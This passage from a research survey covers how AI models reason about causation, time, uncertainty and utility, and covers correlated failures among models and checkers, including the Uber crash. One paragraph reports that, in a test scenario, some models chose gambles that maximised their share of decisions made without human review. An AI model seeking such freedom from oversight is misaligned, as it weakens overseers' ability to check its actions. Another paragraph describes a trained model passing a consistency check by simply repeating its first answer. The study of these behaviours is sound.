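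The internal beliefs were still not fully accurate, a shortfall the paper calls the observation-belief gap. With the larger models, the probes identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when doing so required one step of inference, but less than 65% of the time when it required two. The beliefs also became less coherent as play went on. The correlation between the models' updates and those Bayes' rule required fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action game and by turn 3 of the other two games.

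The models also had a belief-action gap, like the small model that Okcu and colleagues studied. To see how the researchers measured it here, suppose a player gets these points:

| | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 8 | 2 |
| Player chooses B | 4 | 6 |

If the player believes the opponent has a 70% chance of choosing A, then A is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points and B is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 points, so the player should choose A. The researchers did this calculation with the beliefs they had read from each model. Choosing the best action under those beliefs would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of the two-action games.

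That figure includes tiny gains, since even a model that gave the right action a 99% chance could do slightly better. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. Acting on its internal beliefs would have secured 96.2% of the remaining improvement. The gap persisted when the researchers counted only each model's most likely action.

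However, these payoffs depend on the opponent's strategy, which is the only hidden fact that a simple predictor could estimate from the record of past moves nearly as well as the probe could. The probe may therefore have recovered those moves rather than a conclusion the model had drawn from them. The models' stated beliefs are better evidence because they don't depend on a probe, and the models also earned less than they could have by acting on those beliefs.

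One cause was a bias towards the letter A. Llama 3.1 70B often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. The model still favoured A when the researchers listed B first. Writing the model's internal belief into the prompt reduced the bias but did not reliably raise payoffs. The model's beliefs did have some influence on its choices, though not a dependable one. When the researchers directly altered its internal activity to push it towards a different belief about the opponent, its play in the two-action game moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%.

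Newer models did better. Choosing the best action under GPT-5.4 mini's stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of the games with two actions, but in 28.1% of those with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly avoided the letter bias. The 95% figure therefore doesn't represent current models well, but the three-action result suggests that the gap between stated beliefs and choices can return when the decision gets slightly harder.

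### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a model's fitted utilities worked as goals, the model should work harder when success leads to an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by having their seven models write essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translate Chinese into English. The prompt said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other models compared work done for a high-ranked outcome with work done for a low-ranked one, without knowing which was which.

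| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer against "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The high-ranked outcomes made no clear difference to the quality of the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Encouragement improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement.

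Expected utility alone doesn't predict that a model will work harder for the outcome it ranks higher. If effort has no downside for the model and both outcomes are good, it should do its best for either. Many of the low-ranked outcomes did involve saving lives, but if the models were already doing their best for these, encouragement should have added little. More likely, the rankings reflect how models answer questions about outcomes, while the quality of their work depends on other things, such as direct instructions. The models may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, although their work did get worse when the outcome was harmful.

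An alarming ranking of nationalities is therefore weak evidence that a model will try to advance that ranking in unrelated work. The ranking could still matter when the task involves choosing between people or causes. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier experiments by Slama and colleagues in which models gave donation advice that followed their own preferences.

### Is expected utility a fair standard?

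Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, treats expected utility as a chosen standard rather than the only correct theory of rational choice. He measures how closely an agent follows it with a number α, where

P(agent chooses option a) is proportional to exp(α × expected utility of a)

Stopping the pump has a utility 5 points higher than running it. An agent with α = 0 ignores this difference and stops the pump half the time. The rate rises to 73% with α = 0.2 and 99% with α = 1.

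This measure requires assumptions about what the agent believes and values, because choices alone reveal little about either. A false belief and a wrong utility can lead to the same choice, as with the pump left running. Helzner found that realistic amounts of data gave a good estimate of α but barely narrowed down an agent's beliefs and utilities. He also tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, mainly to show that it can work on real models.

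An agent can be cautious about money or tokens and still maximise expected utility. If its utility is the square root of the number of tokens, a 50% chance of 20 tokens has an expected utility of 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.24, the same as a sure 5 tokens, so it could switch at 5. Mikaelson and colleagues did not separate how much models value extra tokens from their attitude to risk, so a switching point below 9.5 is not necessarily a mistake.

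Calculating an average can be a mistake if it measures the wrong thing. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, an AI system chooses how many of its decisions it may make without human review. It can take a fixed share or a gamble with an even chance of 80% or 10%, which averages 45%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the gamble over a sure 34% because the gamble's average was higher. Claude Opus 5 preferred even a sure 14% to the gamble, arguing that it should not try to maximise its freedom from oversight. It would score badly on a test that equates utility with autonomy. But the scenario does not specify that more autonomy is better, so Opus 5 arguably understood the decision best.

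Some people's choices conflict with expected utility even when the outcomes are simple. In an example that Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second implies the reverse. One response is that these people are mistaken. Helzner points out that the philosopher Isaac Levi could accommodate both choices by allowing some options to be incomparable. In another theory, for cases where the probabilities themselves are in doubt, an agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the plausible probabilities.

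An agent that follows one of these theories could fail a test of expected utility without being brittle. But none of them would justify Llama 3.1 70B's bias towards the letter A, or a preference between two investments that changes when they swap places in a list.

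## Whether the four failures share a common cause

Preferring options labelled A, holding an outdated belief about German tenancy law, and ignoring a confounder look like quite different failures, but critics of AI have long suspected that one missing ingredient explains failures of many kinds. That suspicion combines two claims that need different evidence.

The claim that the four failures share a cause can mean two things. It can mean that one weakness makes a single system misjudge causes, keep stale beliefs, state false confidence and misweigh outcomes, in which case repairing that weakness should improve all four. It can also mean that the same weakness makes several systems, or a system and the checks on it, fail on the same case. A company that has one model act and another review its actions is relying on this being rare. Either claim can be true without the other. Every model on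 the market could have the same four unrelated weaknesses, and a pressure gauge could catch the mistakes of an agent controlling a pump even if one flaw caused all four of the agent's failures.

### When two checkers fail together

Engineers have studied the second problem for decades under the name common-cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The simplest way to estimate it, common in nuclear power and on railways, is the beta-factor model. In this model, β is the share of a component's failures that strike all the components at once. If each of two checkers fails with probability p, then

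P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that separate failures coincide. With p = 1% and β = 10%, the total is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.11%, compared with 0.01² = 0.01% if the checkers were independent.

| Checkers, each failing 1% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
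| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

A modest overlap in the causes of the checkers' failures makes a double failure eleven times as likely, and a third checker then adds almost no protection. With that much overlap or more, an engineer gains more by making the checkers less alike or more reliable than by adding another.

Checkers can also fail together without having the same fault, because some cases are hard. Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and each of two checkers independently misses 10% of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each checker fails on 1% of all cases, but both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases, ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all cases. Joint failures therefore do not prove a shared weakness, although they are just as dangerous to anyone relying on the second checker.

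### Programs written separately

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million more.

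Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The experiment's test statistic implies about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle's vertex between the other two points or at one end. Knight and Leveson thought that the programmers had misunderstood geometry or computer arithmetic in the same ways. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

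Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models (including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three programming languages produced 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages or agent systems did not prevent this, and many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same tests.

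Majority voting still helped. The 17,296 possible groups of three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. However, one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program average would have been only about 173. Voting is good at overruling one bad program. More than half of the single programs never failed, so voting could not improve on them.

Voting helped much less with the shared fault. Eighteen programs each failed between 100 and 1,000 tests, and the published averages imply that all of them failed on the same 419. If so, a program picked at random has a 38% chance of having this fault, and if three are picked, there is a 31% chance that at least two have it, enough to decide the vote. If the 18 programs had failed on different tests, voting would have removed nearly all of these failures.

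The fault was a mistake in geometry. The task is to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Ron and colleagues trace many joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but ambiguity accounts for a smaller group of faults, not this one. The specification has been in print since 1986, so the models may have learned the mistake from existing solutions. The mistake was avoidable, since no program from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first tests failed later.

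### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

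These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of β. Some of the agreement also has explanations other than a shared fault in the models. One wrong option may be more tempting than the rest, to people as well as to models. If the official answer is wrong, accurate models will agree on an answer that is marked wrong. The agreement still matters when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

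Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They scored each pair from 0, for no more shared wrong answers than chance, to 1, for the most possible. To correct for tempting wrong options, they used other models' answers to estimate how tempting each option was. They also measured how alike two models' writing was by checking how much space a compression program saved when it processed their texts together, since shared patterns need storing only once. The average score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, so choosing dissimilar models could roughly halve the shared errors beyond chance but would not eliminate them. The score hardly changed with how similar the models' answers were in meaning.

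The evidence that models make the same errors when estimating probabilities is weaker than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act almost as one forecaster. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the shared outcome produces a high correlation even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose events happen half the time, and two forecasters give unrelated random estimates with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and each forecaster's estimates add 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / 0.29 ≈ 0.86.

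All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is a better sign of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of that error.

Shared training data is one likely reason for such agreement. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses what happens when several models learn from one dataset that may lack a rare group. Suppose one pump in 1,000 is of an unusual type. A random sample of 1,000 pumps has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of including none, and then no model trained on it has any evidence about that type. Retraining on the same sample can't help, but with a sample of 5,000 pumps the chance falls to 0.7%. Other errors come from random choices made during training, and a second training run may well avoid them. A company that wants an independent check therefore needs to know which kind of error it faces.

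These findings support the claim that different models fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. They provide little evidence about whether a single weakness causes the four kinds of failure within one system.

### The Uber crash

One fatal accident is an unusually well-documented case of several errors occurring together in one system. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, so the situation was unusual but foreseeable.

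The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected her, about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
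| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The clearest error concerns time. Whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record, it could not calculate that she was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. This is the reverse of a stale belief, because the discarded evidence was still good.

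The software's handling of uncertainty made the loss worse. The frequent changes of label indicated that it couldn't reliably identify the object, yet it treated each new label as certain. It also assumed that an unknown object would stay still. If it had assigned probabilities to vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian, it could have kept a single track, since all three labels referred to the same object moving from left to right.

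The role of causation is harder to judge. The software predicted where things would go partly by assigning them goals, such as following a lane, but crossing the road away from a crosswalk was not among the goals it could assign. We could call this a gap in its model of why people move, but it is also the same error as that of the agent that left electrical faults off its list of causes, which is a failure of reasoning about uncertainty. The software did work out the effect of its own braking, and concluded that braking within its limits would no longer prevent the collision.

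The software's response to that conclusion was an error of utility, because the design in effect gave no value to hitting someone at a lower speed. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software waited one second before any emergency braking. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently.

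Together, these errors used up the time available to brake. The software needed 4.4 seconds to predict that she would be in the car's path, and the deliberate wait took another second, which left 0.2 seconds before impact. Correcting just one of the errors might have saved her. Even late braking might still have helped, judging by Volvo's simulations of its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In the simulations, Volvo's system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 of 20 variations, and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance.

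The repairs suggest that the software had several weaknesses rather than one. Uber changed the software to keep an object's track when its label changed, added crossing anywhere as a possible goal for pedestrians, phased out the one-second wait before braking, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. Better tracking alone would not have made the software treat a less severe collision as a better outcome.

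The checks on the software failed too. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. About five months earlier, Uber had removed the second operator from each car, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones. The software, the operator and Volvo's brakes had no technical fault in common, but they were connected by Uber's management of risk, which the investigators criticised at length as an inadequate safety culture.

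People watch a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, so making the software more reliable can weaken the human check on it. An engineer who looked only for a fault shared by the software and the human check would miss this connection.

### Rival explanations

The Uber software followed rules that its designers had chosen, which makes its errors fairly easy to trace. For language models, researchers have to infer the causes of errors from behaviour. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the proposed explanations. The first five rows of the table come from its list, and the last two are alternatives. The evidence comes from experiments described in earlier sections.

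| Explanation | What fits it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Limited working memory | GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning | Models wrote that a date had passed, then told users to prepare for it |
| Weak inhibition: a learned pattern overrides the case at hand | Models applied repealed law, and Jev failed an edited version of a textbook puzzle | Models gave incoherent probabilities in newly written cases with no familiar answer |
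| Training to predict the next word | Models can answer questions about causes from surface patterns | This training tends to produce good calibration |
| Later training on human preferences | Overconfidence rose after such training | Models without it still revised their beliefs too little |
| Learning from text without acting | Models sometimes take an observed rate for the effect of an action | Recent models learned the rules of unfamiliar games by experiment |
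| Ambiguous questions | A scorpion in a boot does not prove that its owner has moved house | Swapping two investments in a list changed how models valued them |
| Separate weaknesses in each concept | Filtering statutes by date fixed many legal errors but would not help a model weigh stakes | Models fail to act on correct facts in tasks of very different kinds |

No cause in the table explains all four failures. The table omits shared training data because that mainly explains why different models fail alike, rather than why one model fails in four ways.

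Weak inhibition is the best candidate for a single cause. Besides the cases in the table, it covers Kimi K3.1's continued use of benchmark rules after researchers had contradicted them. Song and colleagues also cite work on a related problem, in which earlier information interferes with retrieving newer updates far more in models than in people. That would help explain why assistants accept an old fact about a user after reading news that contradicts it. But "weak inhibition" nearly restates the observation that models stick to familiar patterns. To count as an explanation, it has to predict something new, for example that the models most likely to apply a repealed law are also the most likely to fail edited puzzles.

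The other broad candidate for a common cause is a failure to act in line with beliefs. Models have failed in this way when planning around a date, looking for a key and deciding whether to answer a question, so the problem is not limited to one concept. But it can't explain failures in which the belief itself is wrong.

One error can also show up in several tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro ignored a confounder, it gave two probabilities that contradicted each other, so a tester could have recorded the mistake under causation or uncertainty. Some overlap is unavoidable because one decision rule uses all four concepts. The theorems about world models show that a robust agent needs causal knowledge, but they don't show that an agent with this knowledge will also be well calibrated or value the right things.

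### Whether the abilities rise and fall together

If one weakness lies behind all four failures, models that are bad at one concept should tend to be bad at the others, and training on one should help with the rest. A brief search found no study that tested the same models on each of the four concepts and compared the results, and none that trained models on one concept and tested them on another. The closest evidence is about broader abilities.

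Factor analysis identifies a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores vary together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to leading models' scores on ten benchmarks in subjects such as science, programming and mathematics. A single factor explained 75% of the variation. Earlier studies, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), had mixed results. One study of 29 models found three separable abilities (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), although comprehension was moderately correlated with the other two. Another found a general factor that affected every benchmark and a second, more specific factor.

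A general factor among models is weak evidence of a common cause within a model. Newer models with more training do better at nearly everything, much as older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. The amount and quality of training are therefore confounders, and the abilities could rely on entirely different mechanisms. The ten benchmarks also measure accuracy rather than brittleness, and none of them isolates causation, time, uncertainty or utility.

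Altering a model directly avoids the problem of comparing models of different ages. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) disabled one ability at a time in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, and measured how far its scores fell on ten benchmarks. Disabling causal reasoning and disabling temporal reasoning produced similar losses, with a correlation of about 0.98 across the benchmarks. However, the same two benchmarks had the largest losses in both cases and also when quantitative, inductive or analogical reasoning was disabled, so they may simply be sensitive to the loss of any ability. The correlation therefore may not show that causal and temporal reasoning share much of the same mechanism.

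Research that tests models as psychologists test people doesn't settle the question either. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, interprets failures on separate tests as symptoms of one basic lack of understanding. It also describes models' abilities as much more uneven than people's. That unevenness could come from one deep limitation that affects performance on some tests more than others, or from many separate limitations.

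The evidence on training is better, but it covers only reasoning about time. Researchers often divide such reasoning into arithmetic, such as adding days to a date, and semantics, such as working out which event came first. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) checked whether training on one kind of question improves performance on other questions of the same kind. They used two benchmarks that each contain both kinds. They trained six small open models on one kind from one benchmark, rewarding correct answers, then tested them on both kinds from both benchmarks.

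Average accuracy rose by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points on questions that resembled the training data. On the other benchmark's questions of the same kind, such as date arithmetic, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.1.

One possible reason is that the benchmarks test something other than the skill they are named for. When Abbood and colleagues had GPT-4o rate what each question demanded, the arithmetic and semantic questions did not form separate groups. Performance depended more on knowledge, such as how long things usually take, than on calculation or logic. Practice on one benchmark would then teach a model that benchmark's facts and format.

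If training on some questions about time doesn't help a model answer others, it is unlikely to improve calibration or the weighing of outcomes. However, the models had only 3 to 12 billion parameters, and each training run was short and used a single source. Training of this type on mathematics has improved results on other mathematical tests, so the gains need not be narrow. A larger model trained on many sources might have to learn what they have in common.

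Researchers could test for a common cause directly by taking several dozen models of different sizes and ages and measuring how much each model's accuracy falls between familiar and altered problems on each concept, adjusting for general ability. If the models with the largest falls on causation also had the largest falls on time, uncertainty and utility, a common weakness would become much more plausible. Training some of the models on altered causation problems alone and repeating all four measurements would show whether improving reasoning about causation also helps with the other three concepts.

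## Training models to reason with the concepts

Abbood and colleagues trained small models on questions about time, and the models got better at similar questions but hardly improved on a second benchmark. The training rewarded correct answers, the usual way to teach a model to reason. Several research groups have tried other training signals that teach a model how strongly the evidence supports an answer, or which facts should stay the same when another changes. Most of the language models in these experiments are small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about how much today's best models would gain.

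### Imitating an ideal reasoner

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models act as flight-booking assistants for simulated users. In each of five rounds, the assistant saw three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommended one. It then learned which flight the user chose but not why, so it had to infer the user's preferences from their choices.

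With only 624 possible sets of preferences, a simple program can do this optimally. It starts by treating all 624 as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. Suppose a user prefers a nonstop flight for $750 to a much longer one with two stops for $100. The program rules out users who care mainly about low prices, but it can't yet tell whether this user dislikes stops or long journeys. After one round, it recommended the right flight from new sets 58% of the time, and after five rounds, 81%. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Giving models 30 rounds, or asking them to reason step by step, made little difference.

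Bayesian teaching trains a model to predict this program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, from ten recorded conversations with each user. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues trained other copies of the model on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. The table gives Gemma's accuracy in the final round. Neither kind of training included hotels or shopping.

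| Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Right answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| The ideal reasoner's guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same order on all three tasks.

Training a model on the ideal reasoner's guesses works better than training it on the right answers, even though the guesses are often wrong. In the first round, the assistant knows nothing about the user, so nothing in the conversation explains why the right answer is right. A model trained on right answers therefore learns to pick a flight that the evidence doesn't support, whereas the ideal reasoner's guesses depend only on what the user has revealed so far. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026), van Steenkiste and Linzen, two of the researchers, write that they expected these guesses to teach the model to stay uncertain and update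 its beliefs.

The improvement in web shopping is the most useful result, because shoppers' preferences are too varied for anyone to write an ideal reasoner that infers them. But all three tasks involve inferring a person's tastes from their choices, so the experiment doesn't show that the training would help a model diagnose a faulty pump.

The benefit was also less clear with real people. Untrained models did well immediately, probably because most people like cheap flights, but did not improve over the rounds. The trained models improved, though only some beat their untrained versions. They also beat the ideal reasoner, which assumes that people always choose according to their preferences.

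### As Bayesian as their beliefs allow

A trained model that recommends the wrong flight may have misjudged the user, or judged the user correctly and then chosen badly. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues separated these errors in the Gemma models that Qiu and colleagues had trained (*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, 2026). They used linear probes to read each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, then calculated which flight had the highest expected utility under those beliefs. The table shows how often the model's own recommendation and the calculated one matched the ideal reasoner's.

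| Training | Model's own recommendation | Recommendation calculated from its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The ideal reasoner's guesses | 84% | 86% |
| Right answers | 69% | 78% |

The title's phrase refers to the first row. Perfect calculation from the model's beliefs about the user would add only 2 percentage points, so most of the remaining errors come from those beliefs. The model trained on right answers would gain 9 points, because it holds information that it doesn't use.

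The right repair depends on whether the error is in an agent's beliefs or in how it chooses. If an agent controlling a pump underestimates the risk of failure, its estimate needs correcting, but if it leaves the pump running despite a correct estimate, the way it chooses actions has to change.

The 2-point figure depends on how accurately the probes measure the model's beliefs. If the measurements are poor, recommendations calculated from them will be worse than they should be, and the model will seem closer to its limit than it is.

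Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the models act on these beliefs. They altered the models' internal activity to implant a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices, then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. A model that ignored the implanted belief would score about 50%. The model trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses scored 77%, and the one trained on right answers scored 52%. Implanting the first model's beliefs in the second raised its score only to 61%, so the training seems to have improved both the beliefs and their use. This result is encouraging because other models have often failed to act on their beliefs, but it comes from a single, highly structured task.

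### Rewarding honest confidence

Bayesian teaching needs an ideal reasoner to imitate, and for most questions nobody can build one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, need only questions with known answers. Ordinary training of reasoning models gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes guessing pay. In their version, the model also states its confidence q, and

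reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared gap is the Brier score, and lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it is right and 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 if it is wrong.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average Brier score is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the last term. The term (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its honest confidence. The table shows this for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

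| Stated confidence | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Training on the Brier score alone would backfire, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. The point for a right answer prevents this by making answers that are more likely to be right score higher. If a model's stated confidence matches its chance p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49, one with a 20% chance earns 0.04, and an absurd one earns nothing.

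Some scoring rules that reward honesty lack this property. The logarithmic rule penalises a wrong answer by −log(1 − q), which has no upper limit. Under that rule, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the absurd answer would score higher.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

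| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other benchmarks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model rating confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Adding the Brier score barely reduced accuracy. On the other benchmarks, it more than halved the calibration error left by ordinary training, but the remaining error of 21 points is still large. The second model's calibration error was nearly as low, but it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, it would rate the right answer higher about 58% of the time, compared with 68% for the model trained with the Brier score.

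The gain came mostly from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error on similar questions from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of only 9 points even without that analysis. On unfamiliar questions, it was still overconfident, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 100%.

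### Changing a problem and changing it back

In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose double counterfactual consistency, a signal for causal reasoning that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A model answers a question, makes up a hypothetical change and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match.

In one of their examples, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, worked through it in three steps:

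1. It calculated that the shop sold 40 − 10 − 5 = 25 OLED televisions.
2. It supposed that a promotion sold five more smart TVs while the total stayed at 40, which gave 40 − 15 − 5 = 20.
3. It cancelled the promotion and got 25 again, so it passed.

Phi-4 correctly calculated that a collection of 62 toys contained 14 bouncy balls, given that the other 48 toys were blocks, stuffed animals and rings. It then changed the total to 70, which gave 22 bouncy balls, but failed when it tried to undo the change. It restored the total to 62 but also reduced the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6, and got 16 bouncy balls instead of 14. An intervention should set one variable and leave alone everything that doesn't depend on it, so the number of stuffed animals should have stayed at 8.

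Unlike an ordinary variation test, this check doesn't require anyone to write the changed question or work out its answer. However, a model can pass without reasoning well. The third answer can be calculated from the original numbers, so a model that answered 25, 30 and 25 to the television question would pass despite getting the hypothetical case wrong. The questions are also a limited test of causal reasoning, since changing a number in a story involves no confounders.

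Lin and colleagues used the check as a filter, having a model try again until its first and third answers matched, and as a reward for training the model to make them match. Filtering took about four attempts on average. Both uses raised the accuracy of most of the six small models on grade-school mathematics problems with an added condition or an irrelevant fact, and the reward helped slightly more. On altered programming puzzles, the Llama models improved and others got worse. The models showed little or no gain on the original mathematics problems.

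These results don't show whether the training carries over to new kinds of task, because each model trained on the same questions used to measure its progress, although the reward did not reveal the answers.

Training can also teach a model to repeat its first answer. One question said that Randolph, who is five years older than Sydney, would reveal his age only if he was at least 63 years older than her. Otherwise the answer was 0. After longer training than usual, Llama 3.2 3B wrote that 55 is at least 63 and answered 55. It then failed to undo its own hypothetical change, but passed the check because it answered 55 again. Lin and colleagues recommend stopping training early, or running the three steps separately so that the model gives its third answer without access to its first.

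### Invariant risk minimisation

Another way to teach a system about causes is to look for relationships that hold everywhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so it learns to classify the background and misclassifies cows on a beach.

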